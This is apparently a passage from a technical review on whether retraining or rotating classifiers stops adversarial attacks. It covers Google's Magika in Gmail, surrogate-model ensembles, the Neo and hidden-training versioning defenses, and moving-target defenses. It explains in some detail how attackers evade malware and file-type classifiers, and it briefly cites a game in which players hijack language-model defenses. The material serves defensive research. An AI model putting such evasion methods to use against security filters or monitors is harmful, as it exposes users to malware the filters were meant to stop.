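*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares a malware detector trained once with one retrained every month. In November 2019 both caught 97.8% of malware. By September 2020 the fixed detector caught 96.2% and the retrained one 99.5%. The fixed detector declined slowly, but by then it missed more than seven times as much malware as the retrained one. In February 2020, however, the retrained detector caught less malware than the fixed one (95.9% against 98.6%), while raising far fewer false alarms. The comparison used ordinary malware, so it measures how fast a detector becomes outdated but not how long an attack on it would keep working.

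*Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering this question. The researchers trained substitute models for 11 real antivirus products and used them to alter malware, which evaded the products 83.78% of the time on average. For seven of the products, they checked the same substitute models against later releases. The models' answers matched those of the products 97.53% of the time at the start, 96.39% after three months and 95.94% after seven.

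An attacker's copy of an antivirus product therefore stays accurate for at least seven months of updates. This is evidence against rotation, but it isn't a fair test. Yang and colleagues found that most detections depended on a few small regions of a file, which is consistent with products that rely heavily on signatures. Vendors continually add new signatures and have little reason to remove old ones that work. The agreement figures also come from a fixed set of files, and a product can give the same results on those files while changing its results on altered ones.

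### From language models to a weekly classifier

Mitra's 7% could be how much of an attack survives one release or how much survives a year, since Gemma 3 came out in 2025 and Gemma 4 in 2026. The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about weekly rotation. If 7% survives each release, almost every old attack on a small classifier that its vendor retrains weekly would stop working within a week. If 7% survives a year and the loss is steady, about 95% survives each week, because 0.95^52 is about 0.07.

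The Gemma comparison is not a reliable guide to weekly classifier updates. Gemma 4 has more than twice as many weights as Gemma 3, and Google may have changed its training data and safety training as well. A weekly classifier normally keeps its architecture and nearly all its data, so attacks should survive an update much better. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, for example, attacks on a file classifier still succeeded 35% of the time, down from 90%, when only the random seed changed.

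A useful measurement would be a survival curve by version. It starts with attacks that work on version v and follows them, unchanged, through later releases:

S(k) = (attacks that work on both version v and version v + k) ÷ (attacks that work on version v)

S(1) is the ordinary transfer rate, and the later points show whether the same attacks keep surviving. For an attacker with 1,000 working attacks, the two possible meanings of a 25% transfer rate lead to very different counts:

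| Releases later | Each attack has a fresh 25% chance each time | The same quarter always survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 63 | 250 |
| 3 | 16 | 250 |
| 4 | 4 | 250 |

In the first case, nearly all the old attacks stop working after a month of weekly releases. In the second, rotation stops no more of them after the first week. The share that still works may not fall steadily, because a later release can regress and become vulnerable again to an attack that had stopped working. Researchers would have to keep testing every attack, including those that have failed.

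They would also need to start from several different versions, since one unusual release could distort the whole curve. A second set of attacks, computed anew for every release, would show whether the old attacks had expired or the classifier had become stronger. Unmodified malware from the same families would show how much gets through without any attack, as Mitra's unreworked requests did. Attacks that the vendor has collected need a separate curve from those it has never seen, because retraining on old attacks mostly stops them, as it did for Thakur and colleagues.

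The curve should include dates as well as version numbers, because a vendor choosing between weekly and monthly releases has to know whether attacks stop working because of retraining or because time has passed. Researchers know when they made their own attacks, but the creation time of malware collected in the wild is generally unavailable, as *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out.

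## What did Google find when it retrained a file classifier whose weights were public?

Google found that retraining with a new random seed sharply cut the success of existing attacks, but that an attacker who trained several models could regain most of that success. The classifier was Magika, which identifies a file's type from its contents and which Gmail uses to help detect malware. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, all then at Google or Google DeepMind, attacked Gmail's copy and then tried six ways of replacing it.

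Gmail can't run its best malware scanners on every attachment, because they are slow and each handles only one kind of file. It first runs a quick signature check, then uses Magika and some older tools to identify the attachment's file type, and passes the attachment to the scanner for that type. If Magika mistakes a PDF for a Windows program, the PDF may go to a scanner that isn't designed to detect malicious PDFs, in which case the attacker doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner.

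*Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network with 1 MB of weights that distinguishes 113 file types with about 99% accuracy, after training on 24 million files. The network reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, however long it is, taking 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Gmail and Google Drive run it on hundreds of billions of files a week. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that every day it sends the scanners for Microsoft Office documents several million files that the older tools would not have sent them.

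### A production model that anyone could download

Google released its file classifier, Magika, as open source in early 2024. Its developers warned that attackers could use the public weights to find small changes to files that would fool it, and that making it resistant would take significant work. Gmail adopted it anyway because it was more accurate than the older tools on many important file types. Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail was running the published weights. They sent several files through Gmail, and its behavior matched the public model's. The model was as exposed on Google's servers as it would have been on a phone, because attackers could download the weights without having to extract them.

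The researchers tested 1,130 files, ten of each type. When they ignored whether an altered file would still open, changing 5 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of the files. They then required the altered files to keep working, and tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP, Word and JavaScript. The attack succeeded on 90% of these files with 13 changed bytes, less than 1% of what Magika reads, and on all of them with more.

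To test whether fooling Magika could get malware to a victim, the researchers altered one malicious PDF and, with Gmail's permission, emailed it to a second account of their own, where it arrived. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus products didn't recognize, and they also had to get around Gmail's other file-type checks. The changes this required might stop some recipients' computers from opening the file. The percentages in the study count Magika's mistakes, not delivered malware.

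The number of changed bytes is also a loose measure of the attacker's effort. Most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes near the beginning, so having to change 50 bytes instead of 13 makes an attack only a little harder. The count is mainly useful for comparing defenses.

### A new seed, and an attacker with many models

The team first tried the simplest form of rotation, training Magika again with a different seed and treating the result as Gmail's private model. They gave the attacker everything except the new weights: the design, the training code, and 20 million files from the same kinds of sources as Google's training data.

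Adversarial examples built on one model fooled another 35% of the time with 10 bytes changed. Nasr and colleagues compare this with the white-box attack's 90% success rate, but that attack needed only 5 bytes to reach 90% and succeeded on nearly every file with 10. The drop at equal budgets is therefore somewhat larger than their comparison suggests. Because almost every 10-byte example worked on the model it was built on, 35% is also close to the share of successful examples that transferred to the other model.

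The 35% figure understates an attacker's chances, because the attacker can send several versions of the same malicious file. If each version had an independent 35% chance of getting through, at least one of three would do so 73% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, since if one version is caught, the others are likely to be caught too.

Training more models helps the attacker much more. Nasr and colleagues had the attacker train a group of substitute models with different seeds and look for changes that fooled all of them. Even one additional model improved transfer noticeably. With enough models, the attack succeeded almost as often as a white-box attack on the private model, and it needed fewer changed bytes.

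The reason is that part of each model's gradient comes from its seed and part comes from the task and data, which all the models share. Averaging over many models cancels the first part and leaves the second. An idealized calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose that the gradients of any two models, scaled to length one, have cosine c, and that the attacker uses the average gradient of N substitutes. Its cosine with the gradient of the unseen model is

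c·√N ÷ √(1 + (N − 1)·c)

| Substitute models | Cosine with the target if c = 0.25 | Cosine with the target if c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 64 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| 512 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

In the middle column, an attacker with one substitute does a quarter of the harm of a white-box attack, and one with 16 does nearly half. The gain then levels off because averaging the substitutes captures only what the models have in common. The numbers don't apply directly to Magika, since changing a byte isn't a small step along a gradient, but they show why a few substitutes help the attacker a lot when the models are similar and why even hundreds help little when they aren't.

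Experiments on other classifiers also show that using several substitutes helps. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, found that transfer improved as they added substitutes, and reported success rates above 90% even against proprietary models such as GPT-4o. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), 20 image classifiers were enough to produce targeted attacks on a variety of other models with an average of three queries each.

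This weakens the case for rotating a model by changing only its seed. The attacker's substitutes are samples of what Google's training procedure tends to produce, not copies of a particular release, so a group that fools this month's model should do about as well against next month's. The vendor has to train a new model at every rotation, while the attacker builds the group once. Rotation may also make the group easier to build, since each old version that an attacker extracts is a ready-made substitute trained on the vendor's own data. Nasr and colleagues didn't test a series of releases, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

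Retraining still made attacks harder. Attackers only had to download the original model, but to attack the retrained one they need millions of files and the means to train on them. Fratantonio and colleagues say one training run takes about a week. Some attackers would give up or look for an easier way in.

Real releases change more than the seed. A month after the study, Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) introduced a version that recognizes more than 200 file types and was trained on over 3 terabytes of data, including synthetic files written by Google's Gemini model. Google's *Magika* page on GitHub now lists about 100 million files for training and testing, up from 26 million. Since both versions are public, a researcher could measure transfer between two real releases of the same classifier by counting how many files altered to fool the first also fool the second.

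### Changing the architecture and the input

The team next gave the private model a different architecture from the public one. An attacker with only the public model did worse than when the architectures matched. The attacker then trained substitute models with randomly chosen numbers and sizes of layers, keeping only those that were at least 95% accurate. Attacks transferred better again as the number of substitutes grew, although Nasr and colleagues note that even this can't guarantee evasion if the defender has substantial computing power.

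The third defense changed which bytes the model reads. The private model still took 1,536 bytes from three parts of the file, but the team shifted each part by up to a few hundred bytes and kept the positions secret. Attacks built on a single substitute model then transferred much less often. But the success rate rose above 90% when attacks used groups of up to 4,096 substitutes, each with its own random positions. An attacker who first narrowed down the secret positions by watching how the service classified test files needed fewer substitutes.

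Training 4,096 models at a week per run would still take almost 80 years on one machine, though the researchers must have trained theirs much faster. The defense is weak because there are a limited number of sensible places to read from, and an attacker who can't guess the right one can cover the range.

Neither of these changes made the model less accurate on ordinary files.

### Adversarial training

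For the fourth defense, the team trained the private model on a mix of ordinary files and files altered to fool the public model, with limits of 5, 10 and 15 changed bytes. The resulting models withstood attacks that changed up to about as many bytes as the limit used in training. Past that limit, the attacks' success rate quickly rose to nearly 100%.

Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered files, from 99% to 97% with a limit of 10 bytes and to below 90% with a limit of 15. If the two-point drop carried over to the hundreds of billions of files that Google checks each week, it would mean billions more mistakes. An attacker could also train substitutes in the same way. The team then dropped the approach.

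### Pushing the gradients apart

Unpairing addresses the cause of transfer by training two models so that their gradients point in different directions. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) proposes it for companies that keep a large model on a server and publish a smaller version for phones. Across 19 pairs of image classifiers, attackers who had the small model needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries to fool the large one than attackers without it.

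Their remedy fine-tunes the public model before release, to reduce

L(y, f_public(x)) + λ·cos(∇L_public(x), ∇L_private(x))

The first term keeps the public model accurate. The second penalizes it when its gradient points the same way as the private model's, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The table gives results for a pair of CIFAR10 classifiers. "Relative transfer" is the private model's drop in accuracy under attacks made on the public model, divided by its drop under attacks made on its own weights. The last two columns describe an attacker who starts from the public model and may then send the private model up to 4,000 queries per picture.

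| λ | Accuracy of the public model | Relative transfer | Average queries | Success with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 1.00 | 29 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 1.00 | 135 | 100% |
| 1 | 91% | 0.09 | 3,412 | 15% |
| 10 | 72% | 0.86 | 192 | 97% |

With λ at 1, the public model became nearly useless to the attacker, and accuracy fell by one point. With λ at 0.1, the defense did almost nothing, and with λ at 10, it ruined the model without stopping the attacker. The defense was weaker on ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied pictures, where a compressed public model still had a relative transfer of 0.91 after unpairing.

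For Magika, Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned the public model in this way for ten passes through the data. Accuracy barely changed, and attacks built on the public model alone transferred less well. The attacker then used the same method to make many different unpaired copies of the public model and attacked them all at once. The number of bytes needed for 90% success fell steeply as the number of copies grew. Unpairing makes attacks built on one public model less effective, but it does not make the private model harder to fool for an attacker with a better substitute for it.

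Hong and colleagues had left open whether a vendor's releasing a series of slightly different updates to its public model would make the private model more vulnerable, or defeat unpairing altogether. The Magika result suggests that it could, though the attacker there made the additional models and Google didn't release them.

### The version that Gmail deployed

The sixth defense scrambles the file's bytes before they reach the model. The system takes the usual 1,536 bytes, divides them into 96 blocks of 16 bytes, and runs each block through part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) cipher with a secret key. The model trains only on the scrambled blocks. It can still learn patterns because the key stays the same, so a given block always comes out the same way. An attacker without the key can't predict how changing a byte will change the model's input.

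AES normally runs its scrambling step for ten or more rounds, but Google used only one. Each further round made the patterns harder to learn and significantly reduced accuracy. One round still gave useful protection and added less than a microsecond per file.

To test the keyed model, the attacker trained 512 substitutes, each with a different key and seed, and searched for changes that fooled them all. With 50 bytes changed, about 20% of the attacks succeeded against the private model. In terms of the idealized calculation, models with different keys have little in common, so averaging over them finds few changes that also work on the private model. Nasr and colleagues worked with Google engineers to put the keyed model into Gmail, and report that their earlier attacks no longer work there.

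The result is good, but 20% isn't quite comparable with the figures for the other defenses, because the attacker had 512 substitutes here and up to 4,096 against the shifted input. Some of the remaining successes may not be transfer, since the model also makes mistakes when enough bytes change at random. That weakness also hurts the defender, because attackers can change more than 50 bytes. The researchers also acknowledge that a long search using the service's own answers could still succeed.

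### Why the key has to stay on a server

The deployed defense follows cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Google can publish Magika's design, training code and even a working model, as long as the key and the private weights stay on its servers. An attacker with both could run a white-box attack, which Nasr and colleagues say could succeed.

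A classifier on a phone can't keep its key secret. The phone needs the key to scramble each file, so the key has to ship with the model, and whoever extracts one can extract the other. That attacker then knows every step between the file and the classifier's output, including the scrambling. Replacing the key doesn't solve this, since the new key ships too. It also requires retraining, because a model trained on blocks scrambled with one key doesn't work on blocks scrambled with another.

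Giving different devices different keys would help somewhat. *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) proposed this for cameras, in case an attacker buys a household camera to practice on the same vision system that the manufacturer sells to banks. Each key sets limits on the network's internal numbers during training, and the device raises an alarm when an input breaks them. In one test on small pictures, using an attack known for transferring well between models, a model with a different key still misclassified about 79% of the altered pictures, against 85% for models without keys, but the alarm caught 95.5% of the altered pictures.

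Shumailov and colleagues thought that a vendor could give each bank its own key and divide mass-market devices into several dozen families, as some makers of pay-television cards did. A separate key for every device that sells for a few dollars would be impractical, because each key requires training another model. Families limit the damage from one extraction, since an attack built on one device should mostly fail on devices in other families. The Magika results suggest that this protection would be temporary. An attacker who bought devices from every family would have every model in use, and could look for a change that fools all of them.

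## Can a new version be trained so that old attacks miss it?

A new version can be trained to resist old attacks for a few releases, at least with image classifiers in a laboratory. Two related methods from the University of Chicago add different irrelevant data to each version's usual training data, so that versions doing the same job have different weaknesses. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea in a system called Neo, which also checks each input for signs that someone built it using a retired version. Ding and colleagues later found a better way to choose the extra data. Both methods depend on keeping the current version secret, so they suit classifiers that run on servers better than ones that run on phones.

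### The versioning problem

Suppose a company replaces its deployed classifier after every leak. After i leaks, an attacker holds versions 1 to i and can build examples that fool all of them at once. Version i + 1 has to resist those examples, and the company may have to train it on the data it already has because collecting more can be slow. One of the datasets used in the tests, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, took 20 years to assemble.

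Ding and colleagues measure the threat by compound transfer, which extends the transfer rate to an attacker with several versions:

T(1,…,i → i+1) = (number of x̃ that fool version i + 1 and at least one of versions 1 to i) ÷ (number of x̃ that fool at least one of versions 1 to i)

Here every x̃ comes from an attack on versions 1 to i together. A more careful attacker would send only the examples that fool all the old versions.

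Shan and colleagues instead count the number of breaches recoverable (NBR), which is how many leaks a company can survive before attacks built on the leaked versions succeed more than 20% of the time against the replacement. They chose 20% partly because classifiers often get about that share of ordinary inputs wrong, although their own CIFAR10 model got only 8% wrong. They also reasoned that an attacker would need about five attempts per success. That may deter someone who risks exposure with each attempt, but one success in five would be enough for a scammer who sends out thousands of altered files.

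Before Neo, the obvious candidates were methods that train a group of models not to share weaknesses. Shan and colleagues adapted several of these by deploying the models one at a time. TRS, which pushes models' gradients apart much as unpairing does, averaged less than one recovery on every task. Another method, which trained each model on examples that fooled the others, never averaged more than 1.8 recoveries, even when each version had a different architecture.

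### How Neo makes its versions

Neo trains every version from scratch on the real training data plus hidden data, which are pictures that have nothing to do with the task but carry its labels. Suppose the classifier sorts pictures into airplanes, cats and eight other classes. Version 1 might also learn that stop signs are airplanes and that yield signs are cats, while version 2 learns a different set of absurd pairings. Training reduces

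Σ L(y, f(x)) over the task data + λ · Σ L(l, f(x)) over the hidden data

where l is the label assigned to each group of hidden pictures and λ sets how much they count. Users aren't expected to submit the hidden pictures, so these lessons do little harm. They do change how the model responds to unusual inputs, and adversarial examples are unusual inputs.

In their experiments, Shan and colleagues took the hidden pictures from a generator trained on celebrity faces. Each group came from a small region of the generator's 512-number input, and they estimate there are at least 2⁵¹² possible groups, far too many for an attacker to try. They also trained the network to represent hidden and ordinary pictures similarly, because otherwise an attacker might target only the part of the model that handles ordinary pictures, which changes less between versions.

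Across 100 versions per task, the extra data lowered average accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points compared with a standard model. But the extra data alone barely reduced transfer. Attacks that succeeded 97.2% of the time on a leaked version still succeeded 86.6% of the time on its replacement. The differences between versions are useful mainly because they let a filter recognize the attacks that still succeed.

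### The filter, with an example

An attacker who builds an example on version 1 usually pushes that version's loss for the wrong answer almost to zero. The example may still fool version 2, but by a smaller margin, because the attacker never tuned it to that version. Ordinary pictures aren't tuned to either version, so two accurate versions give them similar losses.

For each input, the filter takes the label that the new version chooses and calculates the loss for that label on the new version and on each retired one. It flags the input if the new version's loss exceeds any retired version's by more than a threshold. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that a version gives to the label, so the gap between two versions is ln(p_old/p_new). In this invented example, version 1 of a sign classifier has leaked and version 2 has replaced it:

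| Input | Version 2's answer | Probability from version 1 | Probability from version 2 | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a speed-limit sign | Speed limit | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Blurred photo of a speed-limit sign | Speed limit | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Altered stop sign that fools both versions | Speed limit | 0.999 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Altered stop sign that fools only version 1 | Stop | 0.001 | 0.90 | −6.80 |

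With a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags only the altered sign that fools both versions. It passes the blurred photo because neither version is confident about it. It also passes the sign that fools only version 1, but this does no harm because version 2 classifies it correctly.

Shan and colleagues prove a simplified version of this. Suppose that near the altered input each version's score is a straight line, and that version 2's line is parallel to version 1's but higher by D. The attacker leaves version 1's score short of its target by r, for a squared loss of r². Version 2's score is then short by r − D, and the loss gap is

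(r − D)² − r² = D(D − 2r)

A thorough attacker makes r almost zero, which leaves a gap of about D². To remove the gap, the attacker would have to stop short by exactly D/2, on the correct side of the target. That takes knowledge of version 2, which the attacker doesn't have. If D is large enough, the example doesn't fool version 2 at all.

### Seven to ten recoveries

After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of adversarial examples on all four image tasks, while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary pictures. Further leaks weaken it because an example built to fool several versions fits each one less closely. On CIFAR10, the loss gap fell from 1.62 after one leak to 0.60 after seven. After one leak, the leaked version gave the wrong answer about five times the probability that the new version did. After seven, a leaked version gave it less than twice the probability, and the filter caught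 81% of adversarial examples.

The average NBR was 7.1 to 7.9 against projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box attack, and 8.7 to 10.9 against two attacks that optimize their examples more thoroughly. This increase is unusual for a defense, but it follows from the formula, since a smaller r makes the gap easier to see.

The 5% false-alarm rate is a serious drawback, because a person who opens 100 web pages a day would get about five false alarms daily. With no false alarms, the system could still recover from about four breaches.

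Shan and colleagues also tried seven attacks designed to get past Neo, giving the attacker 10% of the training data. Some deliberately made examples less thoroughly to close the loss gap. In one of these attacks, fewer than 36% of the examples fooled the new version, and 37% of those evaded the filter, so at most about 13% did both. Other attacks first altered the leaked versions, for instance by trying to replace their hidden data with other data. The largest drop was in the NBR against PGD on CIFAR10, which fell from 7.1 to 5.4. Shan and colleagues expect that someone could design stronger attacks.

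The filter also has to run every retired version on every input. After seven leaks, classifying a CIFAR10 picture took 35 milliseconds instead of 5, and an ImageNet picture took 91 milliseconds instead of 13. The retired versions sit on the same server as the current one, so the next attacker to break in gets all of them, even if they had none before.

### Choosing the hidden data instead of drawing it at random

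Neo picks its hidden data at random. Ding and colleagues asked whether choosing it deliberately could prevent attacks from transferring between versions. They began with a classifier that separates two classes of points in the plane with a straight line, a case simple enough for exact proofs. Each version wrongly accepts the points in some region, and an attacker can use any of those points. Transfer from version 1 to version 2 is the share of version 1's region that version 2 also accepts.

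In this setting, a single hidden point can determine where the line goes. Hidden points placed symmetrically on opposite sides of the horizontal axis can give two versions whose regions don't overlap, so that transfer is zero. Two points chosen at random have an even chance of falling on the same side, which leaves a lot of overlap. For longer sequences, Ding and colleagues can only limit compound transfer. In their worked example the limit is 17% for four versions, 32% for six and 37% for eight. (A summary table in the paper gives higher limits for six and eight, which don't match the calculation in its appendix.)

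The proofs don't cover neural networks, for which Ding and colleagues use a search based on the same ideas:

1. They train an ordinary model and record its features for each picture, which are the internal numbers that the model computes before choosing a label.
2. They select pictures at the edge of each class and multiply their features by a number between 1.1 and 1.5, which moves them farther out. Each resulting point defines one possible version.
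3. For each point, they take 2,000 generated faces and alter them until the ordinary model's features for them are close to that point. They label these faces with the class that they want to protect, meaning the wrong answer that an attacker would want.
4. They train a new model from scratch on the task data plus this hidden data, which amounts to 20% of the protected class's original training data. Repeating this gives a pool of 50 candidates.
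5. To choose the next version, they attack all the earlier ones together and try the resulting examples on the remaining candidates. They deploy the candidate that the fewest examples fool.

Each version uses one feature point per protected class because the effects of several points would partly cancel out. The search greedily picks the best candidate for the next release without planning further ahead, because the company doesn't know how many leaks there will be.

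Protecting only one class is a limitation for a system that recognizes ten kinds of object, but it suits a malware detector because every attacker wants its files labeled "harmless". When Ding and colleagues protected three classes instead of one, compound transfer to the eighth version rose from 75% to 86%.

### Results over eight versions

Attacks built on a single earlier version transferred poorly, with averages of 19% on CIFAR10, 13% on skin lesions and 2% on faces. Attacks built on all the earlier versions did much better. These are the CIFAR10 results for PGD:

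| Version under attack | Leaked versions | Compound transfer | With Neo's filter | Careful attacker | Careful attacker, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7% | 1% | 7% | 2% |
| 3 | 2 | 26% | 7% | 27% | 6% |
| 4 | 3 | 35% | 10% | 36% | 10% |
| 5 | 4 | 51% | 20% | 54% | 21% |
| 6 | 5 | 61% | 25% | 66% | 25% |
| 7 | 6 | 71% | 25% | 77% | 27% |
| 8 | 7 | 75.2% | 22.5% | 84% | 28% |

By Shan and colleagues' 20% standard, hidden training alone recovers from one breach on CIFAR10, and adding the filter raises that to about four.

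Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attacked up to 64 image classifiers at once. Each doubling of the number of models increased success against an unseen model by roughly the same amount. In the table, going from one leaked version to two adds 19 percentage points, and going from two to four adds 25. The comparison is loose because they used many different architectures. Some of the rise in the table also comes from the greedy search, which uses the best candidates first.

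In Ding and colleagues' tests, randomly chosen hidden data did far worse. By the eighth version, 99.93% of examples transferred without the filter and 56% with it. This is hard to reconcile with Neo's original results, where the filter still caught 81% of attacks after seven leaks. Ding and colleagues trained their CIFAR10 models for 20 passes through the data, while Shan and colleagues used 100, and the two groups' attacks may also have differed. Whatever the cause, the reported figure of seven to ten recoveries depends heavily on the setup.

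Ding and colleagues also compared hidden training with changing only the starting weights or only the order of the training data. On CIFAR10, hidden training had clearly lower compound transfer than either, with two architectures. They show the comparison in a chart without exact figures. This fits the Magika experiments in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, where a new seed alone gave only limited protection.

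The results may be slightly optimistic because the greedy search screened its candidates with PGD examples made from test images, and PGD was also the main attack in the evaluation. Hidden training still did better against the two other white-box attacks, which is somewhat reassuring.

### What a pool of versions costs

Hidden training had little effect on accuracy. Models trained this way averaged 91.4% on CIFAR10, against 92.1% for an ordinary model, and 98.6% on faces, against 98.9%. On skin lesions, accuracy rose from 88.7% to 90.5%, probably because the task has few training images and the hidden data acted as extra ones.

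The expense is in training 50 models to choose eight. Ding and colleagues report the time for one pass through the data on one Titan RTX graphics card. Multiplying by the number of passes gives approximate totals:

| Task | One ordinary model | Training 50 candidates | Making their hidden data | Choosing the sequence of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 12 minutes | 9.7 hours | 1 hour | under 45 minutes |
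| Skin lesions | 32 minutes | 46 hours | 11 hours | under 2 hours |
| Faces | 21 minutes | 31 hours | 2.4 hours | under 2 hours |

Averaged over eight versions, each release takes about 7 to 14 times as much computing as ordinary training. TRS required even more. Training eight models together with it took more than 100 minutes per pass on CIFAR10 and more than 16 hours per pass on the other two tasks, where Ding and colleagues could not complete the training.

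Hidden training is practical for small classifiers. These tasks are small, though, and Ding and colleagues say that the resources needed to train the pool kept them from testing ImageNet. At Magika's pace of about a week per training run, training 50 candidates would take almost a year on a single machine. A vendor could train them in parallel, or train a smaller pool and accept that more attacks would transfer.

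Training the pool early lets the vendor replace a version as soon as it leaks, without taking the service offline. The vendor then has to guard the unused candidates, since anyone who steals the pool also has the future versions.

### On devices

An attacker who extracts the current version from a phone can attack it directly, without relying on transfer from another version. Shan and colleagues' white-box attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time on versions the attacker held, and hidden data does not lower that figure. Both methods therefore protect a user's device only until the attack-ready delay ends.

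The compound transfer results in the table also look worse for a vendor who rotates on a schedule than for one who replaces a version only after a break-in. Attackers can get every shipped version, so the number of leaked versions grows with each release. A weekly schedule reaches the eighth version in seven weeks, and a quarterly one in 21 months. By then, three-quarters of the examples built on earlier versions would work on the new one on the day it ships. Faster rotation gives attackers less time with each version, but it also uses up such a sequence sooner. But both studies kept the task's training data fixed. A vendor who adds new data each time might do better, though nobody appears to have measured by how much.

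Neo's filter is poorly suited to classifiers that run on users' phones, because each phone would have to store and run the retired versions. Someone installing the app for the first time could extract all of those versions at once, along with the filter, and design examples that pass both the filter and the current classifier. None of Shan and colleagues' adaptive attacks assumed this much knowledge, since their attackers never had the current version's weights.

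A server-side filter works only if every input reaches it. In Chrome's phishing check, a page that fools the on-device model never triggers the server check, so a filter on Google's side would not receive it. Sending every page to the server would solve this but would give up the privacy and speed of a local check.

Attackers who have the classifier on their own device can also test it as often as they like. Shan and colleagues assume limited access to the new version and rely on server defenses to stop attackers who send it many queries. When the classifier runs on an attacker's own phone, there is no server to detect those queries. Even a few queries help a lot, and the attack in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* needed at least thirty times fewer than earlier methods.

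Noticing a leak matters more on servers than on devices, where the vendor can assume one has happened. But defenders can be slow to respond. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied a game in which players write defenses for a language model and try to hijack one another's. After players changed a breached defense, the success rate of the kind of attack that had beaten it fell by 13 to 36 percentage points relative to other players' defenses (95% confidence interval). But owners returned to the game within a week after only 27% of 12,531 breaches. Companies presumably watch their servers more closely than players watch a game.

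Hidden training could still help a device vendor against replayed attacks. If scammers leave up pages tuned to last month's phishing model, Ding and colleagues' method might catch most of them as soon as the new model arrives, especially early in the sequence, when only 7% of examples transferred. The benefit is smaller while an update is spreading, because users run a mix of versions and an attacker who has extracted all of them can attack them together. More than 90% of the examples that Ding and colleagues built this way fooled every version the attacker held.

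### Since 2022

Hidden training built on Neo. As of October 2026, no later method seems to extend hidden training, and nobody seems to have published an attack on Neo or hidden training. The lack of attacks is weak evidence that they are secure, because few researchers appear to have tried to break them.

Ding and colleagues tested one way of attacking several models together and called for tests of stronger methods. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reduces the computation such attacks need by using only some of the available models at each step. In one test with four models, using two at a time cut the running time from 5.4 to 3.1 minutes and memory from 18.4 to 11.2 GB. Average success against eight other models and defenses fell only from 45.2% to 44.4%. A long series of old versions therefore adds little to an attacker's work.

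Knowing how the defender trains its models can also help an attacker. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) finds that attacks work better on average when the attacker's substitute is defended if the target is, and undefended if it isn't. By this logic, an attacker who knows that a vendor trains with hidden data should train substitutes with hidden data of their own. Shan and colleagues tested a similar attack, replacing the hidden data in leaked versions, and it had modest success. But their attacker had only a tenth of the training data, and some attackers could collect much more.

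Another approach varies the model between users instead of over time. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) proposes giving each buyer a different copy, so that an attack built on the attacker's own copy may fail on the victim's. In *Adaptive Attractors* (2023), the seller produces the copies by rewriting some of the model's parameters, without retraining. This suits phones better in one respect, because installing the app doesn't give an attacker the victim's copy. But the attacker can combine several copies, as with Sitatapatra's device families. Both papers call this a collusion attack, and it is compound transfer across users instead of releases. They also assume that buyers can see only a copy's answers, but someone with the app on their phone can extract the copy's weights.

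A vendor could instead try to make the stolen copy useless. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes AdaLoc, which locks a model so that it works properly only with a key, and is designed to keep the lock working after the vendor updates the weights. Without the key, a thief could not easily use the copy to build adversarial examples. A phone that runs the model has to hold the key, so the lock would help there only if both the key and the unlocked model stayed in hardware that the phone's owner can't read.

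## How have moving-target defenses for classifiers held up?

Moving-target defenses for classifiers have done well in their designers' tests against attackers who know only the original model. They have done much worse against attackers who imitate the defense or use a stronger attack. In almost all of these tests, the attacker never gets hold of the models in use.

Moving-target defense comes from network security. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) gives the example of computers that keep changing their network addresses, so that attack traffic goes to the wrong place. *Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) cites address space layout randomization, which shuffles where the parts of a program sit in memory and so breaks attacks that rely on a fixed location.

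Changing an address is easy, and the new address is unrelated to the old one. Replacing a classifier is more constrained, because the new model has to give the same answers on nearly all ordinary inputs, and models that agree on ordinary inputs tend to share weaknesses.

### New models made inside the car

Song and colleagues designed their defense for cars that recognize traffic signs. The manufacturer installs a factory model and the data used to train it. Each car then makes its own models when its computer is idle, for example while charging overnight:

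1. The car adds random noise to the factory model's weights. For each table of weights M, the noise lies between w·min(M) and w·max(M), where w sets its strength.
2. It retrains the disturbed model on the original data until accuracy on held-out pictures has stopped improving for five passes. The result is called a fork model.
3. It repeats this until it has 20 forks.
4. It shows every new picture to the forks. If they disagree, the car treats the picture as an attack and either uses the majority's answer or asks the driver.

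Each car draws its own noise, so its forked models differ from every other car's. An attacker who buys the same type of car can extract the factory model and that car's forks, but not the forks in the victim's car.

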